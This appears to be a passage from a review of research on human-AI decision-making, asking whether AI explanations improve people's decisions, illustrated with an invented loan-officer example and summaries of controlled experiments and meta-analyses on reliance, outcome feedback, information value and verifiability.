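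The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker can know. If only six of the 13 loans on which the officer alone is right contain a recognisable sign that the AI is wrong, such as a car loan about to end, a realistic benchmark would be 86. The officer, who scored 83, would then have achieved half of the possible gain instead of less than a quarter. When every case is unique, Guo and colleagues' main calculation in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know who was right. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which avoids this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

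Schemmer and colleagues' ratios have a related weakness, because they are based on how each choice turned out. Suppose the AI is right about 95% of applications of a certain kind, the officer is right about 70%, and nothing in the file shows which ones the AI gets wrong. Her best policy is then to follow the AI, but whenever she gives up a correct initial decision for the AI's wrong one, it counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld distinguish this outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what was known at the time. Guo and colleagues propose a measure of strategy-graded reliance.

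Both methods require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, so 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a two-step procedure. In a bank, the recommendation would often appear together with the application, and this difference can affect how people use the advice. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to assess defendants' risk of re-arrest, and some recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, those people had a lower reliance loss than the others but a slightly higher discrimination loss. An officer's ratios in a two-step test may therefore not reflect how she would use the advice at work.

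### Whether a team must beat both its members

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if it produces complementary performance, whatever the values of the two ratios. By this standard, the loan officer relies appropriately both with and without explanations, although with explanations she accepts eight of the 13 wrong recommendations that she would have rejected on her own.

Comparing the team with the AI alone makes most sense if the bank is free to let the AI decide. The law may not allow this (the GDPR, for example, limits solely automated decisions), or the bank may want a person to answer for each refusal. If the officer scores 78 with advice, she doesn't achieve complementary performance, but she makes three more correct decisions than she would unaided. When a person has to decide, this improvement is what matters to the bank and its applicants.

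Comparing her only with her unaided self has the opposite fault. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading the file scores 80, which is higher than her unaided 75. But she has not really decided anything, and a law that requires a human decision presumably requires more than a signature. Her relative self-reliance would be zero, so a bank that keeps officers to catch the model's mistakes could set a minimum for this ratio alongside a target for accuracy. By that standard the version without explanations is clearly better, since accuracy is equal and the officer resists nine wrong recommendations instead of five. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people's duty of oversight in high-stakes decisions could lead to a different definition, but they base theirs on performance.

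Complementary performance also gives the wrong answer if it counts errors equally when their costs differ. Suppose that in all 31 disagreements the AI recommends approval and the officer would refuse. Each of her errors loses the bank 1,000 dollars of profit from a sound borrower, while each of the AI's loses it 5,000 dollars on a loan that isn't repaid.

| | Correct decisions | Cost of errors in the 31 disagreements |
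|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 75 | 18,000 dollars |
| AI alone | 80 | 65,000 dollars |
| Officer with AI advice | 83 | 26,000 dollars |
| Officer with AI advice and explanations | 83 | 42,000 dollars |

The shared errors cost the same in every row. The officer with advice is more accurate than either the AI or the officer alone, but her decisions cost more with advice than without it, and the explanations add another 16,000 dollars. Guo and colleagues' framework can represent this because it scores decisions by their payoffs. With these figures, the officer alone becomes the baseline, and the team performs worse than that baseline.

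Calculating accuracy, the ratios and the payoffs requires knowing the right answer. A lender does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can calculate these figures only on past cases with known outcomes, such as loans it granted. Those borrowers had passed an earlier check and may differ from new applicants. Raees and Papangelis point out that output from generative AI often has no fixed right answer. If an AI drafts a letter and the officer rewrites half of it, counting correct switches and refusals cannot show whether she relied on the AI appropriately.

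## Whether explanations improve decisions: the controlled experiments

In the invented loan data, the officer made 75 correct decisions alone, 83 with the model's advice, and 83 with advice and explanations. A researcher who compared only the first and last figures would correctly report that explained advice improves decisions by eight percentage points, but would miss that the advice alone produced the same improvement.

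### Choosing the comparison group

A controlled experiment usually assigns people to groups at random, gives one group AI advice with explanations, and compares its decisions with those of another group. The effect this measures depends on what the other group receives.

| The other group receives | The difference measures |
|---|---|
| No help | The combined effect of the advice and the explanation |
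| A recommendation | The effect of the explanation, including any hint it gives about how sure the model is |
| A recommendation and a confidence score | What the explanation adds to a number that most models can already supply |

An explanation can look more useful than it is if it also hints at the model's confidence. For example, anyone who adds up the contributions in the loan model's attribution table can work out the confidence score. If the comparison group sees no score, the group with the table may make better decisions only because it has this extra information, and a bank could get the same benefit by displaying the score alone.

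*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared people who made decisions without AI, with an AI's predictions, or with both predictions and explanations. Participants chose between two answers in cases taken from real data. The predictions tended to help them, but the explanations gave no further benefit.

Many earlier studies had seemed more favourable. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined eight of them. In all eight, explanations brought the team's performance closer to the AI's, but the AI would have done better alone. The table shows four of the eight.

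| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When the AI is this much more accurate than its users, they become more accurate just by following its advice more often, so these studies could not show whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes.

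### Matching the AI to its users

Bansal and colleagues designed their own experiments so that simply following the AI would not be enough. They recruited 1,626 people through an online marketplace. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with 50 book reviews, and some answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that the researchers trained further for these tasks. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers then chose cases on which the AI scored about the same, with 84% on each set of reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions.

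One group in each task worked alone. Every other group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score, and most also saw an explanation.

| Condition | What the explanation covered |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | Nothing |
| Top answer | The case for the recommended answer |
| Top two answers | The case for the recommended answer and the case for the runner-up |
| Adaptive | The recommended answer if the AI's confidence was high, and both answers if it was low |

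For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. The researchers also tested a version of the adaptive condition in which one of them chose the phrases to highlight, in case LIME's choices were poor. For LSAT questions, they found no automatic method that could explain the answers, so they used short written arguments, some condensed from a test preparation book.

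Participants had a financial reason to look for the AI's mistakes. They earned 5 cents for each review they judged correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or one dollar for accuracy above 95%. Someone who always followed the AI would get 42 reviews right and earn $2.10, while getting 46 right paid $2.80 and getting 48 right paid $3.40. The incentive was weaker on the LSAT, where the bonus thresholds were only 30% and 50% and always following the AI was enough to reach both. After every item, participants learned whether their answer was correct.

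In the main experiment, people working alone scored 82% on beer reviews. With the AI's advice and a confidence score, they reached 89%, which also beat the AI's 84%. Adding an explanation of the top answer gave 88%. Teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in all three tasks, but in none of them did any form of explanation give significantly better results than the confidence score alone.

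A non-significant result can mean that an experiment was too small. This one reported about 100 people in each group, with scores that typically varied by 5 or 6 points between people. By a rough estimate from these figures, the true effect of the beer explanations probably lies between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of half a point. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for this task and this kind of explanation.

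### Right advice and wrong advice

The similar averages hide two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more likely to accept it whether or not it was correct, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation of its top answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, since most people working alone judged those reviews correctly. Participants who saw the AI make obvious mistakes may have learned to discount it, even when it gave reasons. This fits the sample of comments that the researchers classified, in which 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23%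 for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

However, the exception is small. The AI was wrong about only eight of the 50 book reviews, so a 5% improvement on those eight is less than half a review per person. The researchers proposed their reason for the exception after seeing the results, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

The confidence score was hard to improve on. The adaptive condition split the reviews at the AI's median confidence. In both sets of reviews, the AI was right about 24 of the 25 in the more confident half and 18 of the 25 in the other. Suppose a participant followed the AI on the more confident half and judged the rest without help, with the 82% accuracy of people working alone. The expected score would be (24 + 0.82 × 25) / 50, or 89%, which is what the beer group with confidence scores achieved. This calculation assumes that people find the two halves equally hard,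 and the match does not prove that participants followed this rule. But some described a similar rule, and one reported accepting the AI's answer when its confidence was above 85%.

To beat this rule, an explanation would have to expose the one confident mistake or help people with the reviews on which the AI was unsure. The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But people can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer, and final accuracy did not improve significantly.

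Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a person did not significantly help either, although participants liked them. On beer reviews, 70% said the AI's assistance was useful when it came with these phrases, compared with 57% with only a confidence score.

These results have limits. The participants were online workers doing short tasks with little at stake, and the experiments measured accuracy but not speed. Some participants said the highlights let them read faster, which a company might value even if accuracy stayed the same. For reviews, the AI's answer appeared before participants had formed their own, which Bansal and colleagues think made independent judgement very difficult.

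### The standardised mean difference

One experiment with 100 people in each group cannot detect a very small benefit. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, but it needs a common unit, because they measure performance in different ways. The usual choice is the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual participants' scores vary, and the pooled standard deviation averages the variation within the two groups. An SMD of 0.5 means that the groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation, or 5 points if accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Many meta-analyses use Hedges' g, a version of the SMD that corrects slightly for small samples.

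The beer results show how much the comparison group matters. They are in proportions, so 0.06 is six percentage points.

| People who saw the top answer explained, compared with | Difference in accuracy | Pooled standard deviation | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 0.88 − 0.82 = 0.06 | 0.076 | 0.78 |
| People with advice and confidence | 0.88 − 0.89 = −0.01 | 0.055 | −0.18 |

The same participants' decisions thus count as either a nearly large benefit or a slight loss. The same gain in accuracy also gives a smaller SMD on a test of eight cases than on a test of 50, because people's scores vary more by chance on the shorter test.

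### Three meta-analyses

Schemmer and colleagues published the first quantitative synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), which covered nine articles. Explained advice improved people's performance overall, but explanations had no detectable effect compared with the AI's predictions alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on human-AI teams, with or without explanations, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams did better than people alone, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI, with an SMD of −0.23. The average team therefore fell short of complementary performance.

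Both figures were almost the same in experiments with and without explanations. Compared with people alone, the SMD was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Compared with the better of people or AI alone, it was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the two sets of experiments may differ in other ways. For instance, researchers might add explanations more often when a task is hard.

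The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered far more. Teams did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (SMD 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on relative ability, the type of task and the division of labour.

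Haag examined explanations directly, using 33 studies from 27 articles. He included only classification tasks and only experiments that gave different people different kinds of help. This design prevents people from carrying what they learned from explanations into a later condition without them.

| Comparison in Haag's meta-analysis | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
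| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Against advice alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Against advice alone, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points between people, an effect size of 0.52 is a gain of about five points and an effect size of 0.09 is a gain of less than one.

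A study is at risk of bias if, for example, its authors exclude many participants after seeing the data or do not explain how they assigned people to groups. The apparent benefit of explanations over advice alone rose with this risk, from 0.05 in low-risk studies to 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. The benefit of explained advice over no help was instead larger in the low-risk studies. Weak methods may therefore account for part of the small benefit that Haag attributes to explanations, but they do not explain why people do better with an AI than without one.

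The three meta-analyses are compatible because they make different comparisons. People usually do better with an AI's help than without it. Most of that improvement comes from the AI's recommendation, and the explanation adds little or nothing. The AI alone outperformed the person alone in about two-thirds of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, so a team could do much better than the person and still do worse than the AI. Subtracting one pooled figure from another would be a mistake because each comes from a different mix of experiments.

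The small average may also combine different effects. Haag counted advice with a confidence score and advice without one as the same comparison group. If explanations help partly by hinting at the AI's confidence, their benefit would be larger against a bare recommendation and smaller against advice with a score. The accuracy of the AI matters too. If an explanation raises accuracy by g points when the AI is right and lowers it by l points when the AI is wrong, and the AI is right in a proportion a of cases, then

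change in accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × l

Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation raises people's accuracy by 2 points on cases the AI gets right (g) and lowers it by 6 points on cases the AI gets wrong (l). With an AI that is right 84% of the time, the explanation raises overall accuracy by 0.7 points. At 75% it has no effect, and at 50% it lowers accuracy by 2 points. Two experiments could therefore test the same explanation, find that people respond to it in the same way, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it helps, because their AIs differ in accuracy.

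Choosing a different kind of explanation does not seem to solve the problem. In comparisons with advice alone, Haag found an SMD of 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences between the three were not significant. He suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, though he could not test this with his data. A counterfactual, for instance, may help someone exploring how a system behaves but not someone who has to classify cases quickly.

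Most of these experiments used older classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 meta-analysis, uses AI agents to search for and analyse new studies of generative AI. Its results from 420 papers resemble the earlier ones. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (SMD 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (SMD −0.35). Unlike in the 2024 meta-analysis, gains over people working alone were significantly larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations than in those where it did not.

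This finding does not overturn Haag's. It compares results across different experiments, and the comparison group had no AI, so the systems that explained their answers may just have been better systems. The researchers also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these analyses as exploratory. They checked the AI agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

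### Telling people the right answer

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reply in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that most experiments gave explanations little chance to work. A person who sees reasons for an AI's answers but never finds out which answers were right cannot learn to recognize bad reasons. Outcome feedback, which tells people the correct answer after each decision, would let them learn this. For example, an officer might notice that the model tends to be wrong when job tenure dominates its attribution table.

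Berger and colleagues checked whether the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis gave participants opportunities to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. Only ten papers included conditions with outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed during the study. Berger and colleagues also cite a separate review of 124 studies of human-AI decisions, only six of which gave feedback.

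They then compared teams with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Each 95% credible interval below contains the true value with 95% probability under their Bayesian model.

| | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Difference between the two | 0.60 | 0 to 0.94 |

When the AI gave explanations, the data were 21 times more probable if feedback made a difference than if it did not. There was no evidence that feedback mattered when the AI gave no explanations. These results fit the idea that explanations become useful once people can learn from them.

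The −0.31 means that teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than their better member, as did the average team in the 2024 meta-analysis. This does not imply that explanations made those teams worse than they would have been with advice alone.

None of the 74 studies varied whether participants received feedback, so the gap may have other causes. For example, the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which Berger and colleagues included in their reanalysis, gave feedback after every item. Teams with explanations beat both the people and the AI working alone, which supports a link between feedback and success. But teams without explanations did just as well, and the researchers had deliberately chosen cases on which the AI was no better than its users. If other studies with feedback also matched the abilities of people and AI, the apparent benefit of feedback in the reanalysis could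 have come from the matching. With only ten studies, a few such cases could strongly affect the result.

A direct test would randomly assign people to see explanations or not, and to receive feedback or not. If feedback raised the performance of teams with explanations by 0.60 and had no effect on teams without them, an experiment with about 90 people in each of the four groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect as small as Haag's 0.09 in a two-group comparison would require more than 1,900 people in each group.

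Ahn and colleagues varied both explanations and outcome feedback in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), which Berger and colleagues cite as an example of the research they want. Feedback increased trust more reliably than explanations did, but both had only modest effects on performance. This gives little support to the idea that adding feedback is enough to make explanations improve performance substantially, although a study of one prediction task cannot settle the question.

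The final version of Berger and colleagues' paper has a more cautious title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. It describes the overall advantage of studies with feedback as tentative and calls for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

Even if feedback proves valuable, many workplaces can't provide it as quickly as an experiment can. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. A bank could train its officers on past loans, but an experiment that gives feedback after every decision doesn't test whether the benefit would last after the training ended and carry over to new applicants.

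### Whether participants could have known the best answer

According to Berger and colleagues' summary, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) makes the more general criticism that many experiments never gave participants enough information to identify the best response. Claims that people use AI advice irrationally may therefore be invalid and too pessimistic.

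To work out the best answer, a participant needs to know how likely each outcome is, how reliable the advice is and what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying and recommends approval. At the earlier figures of 1,000 dollars earned on a sound loan and 5,000 lost on a bad one, approval loses 800 dollars on average (0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 5,000 = −800), so refusal is the better decision. If both mistakes cost the same, approval is better. A participant who isn't told the costs has to guess which case applies. If decisions are graded by outcome, even a sensible refusal counts as underreliance when the applicant would have repaid.

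Information about the AI's accuracy can also be missing or misleading. In the hotel review experiment behind the two reliance ratios, the researchers chose reviews on which a usually accurate classifier was wrong half the time. A participant who knew only the classifier's usual accuracy and received no feedback would have been sensible to follow its advice, even though half of it was wrong.

This criticism applies most directly to claims about human failings, such as that people trust AI too much. It is a weaker objection to a randomised comparison of advice with and without explanations. If both groups lack the same information and perform equally well, the explanations still did not help under those conditions. They might help people who know the consequences of mistakes and the model's track record, as an experienced loan officer should.

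The experiments by Bansal and colleagues are less open to the objection than most. The researchers adjusted the AI's confidence scores for reviews to match how often it was right, told participants how they would be paid, and gave them feedback on all 50 reviews. Participants therefore had a fair chance to learn when to follow the AI, but explanations did not improve their overall accuracy.

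## When an explanation can help: information and verification

The people who judged beer reviews could read the whole review, including the words that LIME highlighted. Like these highlights, most explanations in these experiments were computed from material the participants already had. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from such an explanation, which limits the ways it could help anyone else.

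### The information argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Software computes the explanation from the input and the model's output.
2. The decision-maker already has both.
3. An ideal decision-maker also knows how often each combination of input and output goes with each true answer, and can calculate without effort.
4. She could therefore have made her best estimate of the truth before seeing the explanation, and seeing it doesn't change that estimate.
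5. With the same estimate she makes the same decision, so on average she does equally well with and without the explanation.

If a real person does better with the explanation, it must be because she falls short of the ideal in some way. The same is true of the recommendation itself, since an ideal officer who sees every input the model uses learns nothing from its advice either.

An explanation can help even when it follows from what a person already knows. Suppose someone asks whether 8,051 is prime, and an AI replies that it isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. An ideal reasoner would already know the factors, because they follow from the number, but the explanation spares anyone else a long search.

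Some of the premises can fail. If the loan officer sees only a score, she may learn from the attribution table that the applicant's debt ratio is high. An AI may also look up information elsewhere and quote it. The third premise is false for everyone. An officer who is new to the bank doesn't know how often applicants with high debts repay, and she could learn this from a few past cases. LIME's random sampling doesn't affect the argument, because the randomness is unrelated to whether an applicant repays.

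Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several ways a person can fall short. She may take in the input imperfectly, as an officer does when she skims a file. She may also know the odds but choose erratically because she is tired or rushed. An explanation could help with either problem. It can do much less for someone who knows nothing about lending or the model's record, because she has no grounds for judging whether the reasons are good. She would need more direct information, such as the probability that the recommendation is correct.

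### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theorists call anything a person can observe before deciding a signal, and they measure its value by what it adds to the best possible decisions:

value of a signal = expected payoff with the signal − expected payoff without it

In an invented example, 100 people apply for loans and 90 would repay them. As before, the bank earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each default. The model recommends refusing 20 applicants, of whom eight would default and 12 would repay. Five of those 12 have a note in their file about a large car loan that ends next month. Nothing else in the files would help the bank improve on the model's recommendations.

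| Signals available | Best policy | Payoff (dollars) | Value of the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approve everyone | 90,000 − 50,000 = 40,000 | 0 |
| Recommendation | Approve the 80 recommended | 78,000 − 10,000 = 68,000 | 28,000 |
| Recommendation and note | Also approve the five with the note | 73,000 | 33,000 |
| Recommendation, note and attribution table | The same | 73,000 | 33,000 |

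The attribution table doesn't raise the best possible result, which is 73,000 dollars. But suppose a real officer overlooks the note in three of the five files and so earns 70,000 dollars. If the table makes her recheck the debt figure and she then finds all five notes, she earns the full 73,000, so the table is worth 3,000 dollars to her. That is the most it could be worth.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend estimating two of these figures before testing an explanation on people: the most that all the information could add (33,000) and how much of that people's decisions leave unused without the explanation (3,000). If either is small, an explanation has little room to help with the task. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a better benchmark score shows that an AI's output is worth more on its own, but the usefulness of its advice depends on the joint value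 of that output and what the person knows.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed two earlier experiments. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 10 percentage points more accurate with a heat map of influential words than without one, and 8 points more accurate with similar reviews as examples. They were also 7 points more accurate with a heat map that highlighted words at random. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so most of the benefit of the real ones may have come from something else. The highlights may have made people follow the AI, which was far more accurate than they were.

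In the reanalysis of the beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions did not already reflect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman infer that their method would have predicted the disappointing result. That inference goes further than their theory supports, because the estimate covers only the information in the highlights themselves. An explanation can also help by prompting the reader to recheck something in the review, as the attribution table prompted the officer to recheck the file.

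In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the value of information to design a new explanation. They asked 421 people to each estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They disguised two of the six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them. One group saw only the AI's estimate, a second also saw SHAP values, and a third saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own guesses.

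With an AI that used all six features, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only the estimate, 5.88 with SHAP and 6.94 with SHAP and highlights. SHAP values alone added no benefit, while the highlights added about one point. A second AI was equally accurate but did not use the disguised features, so people could learn less from it. With this AI, the highlighted version reduced the error by only 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three versions, so the highlights may have hurt accuracy. The researchers built the information gap into the task and call the experiment a proof of concept. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly proposes that designers model how people interpret information and choose highlights accordingly.

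### Checking the answer

The factors of 8,051 are a useful explanation because multiplying them is much easier than finding them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds on this difference to argue that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Verifiability here means the extent to which an explanation lets someone check the answer with less effort than solving the task alone.

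Fok and Weld's clearest case is a maze. The AI reports that a route to the exit exists and draws it. Finding a route may take a long search, but a person can check the drawn one in seconds by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in mathematics, which nobody knows how to solve quickly, although anyone can quickly check a proposed solution.

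Even here, the check can confirm an answer but can't refute it. A drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Whether one route is enough also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them proves little, and Fok and Weld expect people would need the shortest route to each.

A cited passage can work the same way. For example, an AI asked where Albert Einstein was born might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in an encyclopedia that names the city. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can confirm the answer by reading that sentence.

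Highlighting words in a film review doesn't let a reader verify the AI's classification. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI classifies a review as positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who checks only the highlights will accept the wrong answer. To catch the error, she has to read to the end, which means doing the whole task herself.

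Perfect checking would be valuable even with a poor AI. If an AI is right in a proportion a of cases, and the person accepts only its correct answers and otherwise solves the problem with accuracy h, the team's accuracy is

a + (1 − a) × h

Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time. It would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, or from 50% to 55%.

For the same reason, they consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. A drawn route is just as easy to check if the AI found the exit by some other method and added the route afterwards. Faithfulness matters more to a developer looking for faults in the AI.

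As evidence, Fok and Weld list results from 29 tasks. In the five tasks where the explanation let people check the answer, every team achieved complementary performance, meaning it beat both the person and the AI working alone. Three of the teams in the other 24 tasks did too, but so did people who saw the AI's recommendations and confidence scores without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and drew on studies with published results. They also marked each explanation as either verifiable or not, although they describe verifiability as a matter of degree.

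### Judgements with no cheap check

Loan decisions are a hard case for this theory because nobody can check, when the decision is made, whether an applicant will repay. Of two applicants with identical files, one may repay and the other default. Predictions about reoffending have the same problem. Other judgements, such as whether a design is attractive, have no demonstrably correct answer.

An explanation may still let the officer check part of the reasoning. If the attribution table shows a large contribution from debt, she can ask whether the debt figure is up to date. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose a fatal flaw, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, but they think this rarely helps. An AI can be wrong for a believable reason, as with the film review. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, so rejecting its answer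 may be a mistake. Even someone who correctly spots a flaw still has to solve the problem.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable, arguing that verifiability matters only when the explanation itself reveals the right answer. For example, a notice that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants doesn't let the officer verify anything about the current applicant, but it could make her rely more on what she knows.

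How far the two sides disagree depends on what "verify" means. If any evidence about whether the AI is right counts as partial verification, then the notice counts, and the theory comes close to the truism that useful explanations help people judge answers. If verifying means establishing whether the AI is right with less effort than solving the problem, the theory makes a bold prediction that an experiment could refute. It would then imply that explanations can help little with lending decisions, beyond catching an occasional error in the inputs.

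### When people bother to check

A possible check is no use if nobody carries it out. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice. A person can engage with the task, by solving it or by verifying the AI's answer, or can simply accept the answer. She weighs the effort of engaging against the benefit of being right. In a simplified version of this model, checking is worthwhile when

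probability that the AI is wrong × gain from correcting it > cost of checking

If an AI is right 80% of the time and each correct answer earns a 50-cent bonus, a check that corrects any error gains 10 cents on average. If people valued their time at 4 dollars per 20 minutes, the usual pay in these studies, the check would be worth up to 30 seconds of their time. With a one-cent bonus, it would be worth less than a second.

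The researchers tested the model with 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether people saw a drawn route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance in 50 × 50 mazes, but not detectably in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 ones |
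| Route drawn on the maze or written out as "left, up, right" | 340, half of them from the first study | Overreliance was lower with the drawn route in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286, all but 31 from earlier studies | No overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
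| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for drawn routes than for written ones |

The written route is the most informative result for the theory of verifiability. It contained the same information as the drawn route, and a patient reader could have checked it, but overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. To reduce overreliance, an explanation must therefore be easy to check. The task must also be hard enough for the explanation to save effort, and in the small mazes people could find the exit so easily that a drawn route saved them little.

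The result for medium mazes went against the researchers' prediction. The estimate pointed towards less overreliance, but its margin of error included no effect. The evidence on obvious mistakes is also weak, because only 15 people saw the blue route and the researchers compared them with people from earlier studies. In the last study, people gave up about two cents more pay for a drawn route than for a written one.

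Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately chose ideal explanations, in which every wrong route visibly broke the rules of the maze. An attribution table, by contrast, looks equally orderly whether the recommendation is right or wrong. The experiments therefore show what happens when a reliable check becomes easier, and the researchers caution that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily let users tell whether an answer is right.

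### How people overrule the AI

People sometimes overrule an AI even when they cannot conclusively check its answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while making decisions with an AI's help. Half judged whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies.

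Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with an AI's prediction. For eight cases, the prediction came with a LIME feature attribution. For the other eight, it came with the two most similar training cases, the AI's predictions for them, and their true answers. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on six of the 16.

In the study, three kinds of intuition led participants to overrule the AI. Some had a strong view of the outcome. One, who knew that truck drivers can be well paid, ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others had views about the features and found fault with the AI's explanation, for example because it gave too little weight to age. Participants also had ideas about the AI's limits, for example that it might be biased by gender or handle unusual cases badly.

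Adding up the counts that Chen and colleagues report for the two tasks shows where the explanations differed.

| Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 44% | 61% |
| With AI and feature attribution | 88% | 21% | 63% |
| With AI and examples | 88% | 44% | 71% |

When the AI was right, people improved by the same amount with either type of explanation. When it was wrong, people shown feature attributions did much worse than they had alone, while people shown examples did no worse. Only the teams with examples beat the AI's own accuracy of 62.5%.

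The think-aloud records suggest this was because feature attributions interfered with people's own view of the case. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less", and others felt unsure of their own judgement and deferred to the AI. Examples let people look at the case first and also gave them facts about similar people, from which some participants learned what to look for.

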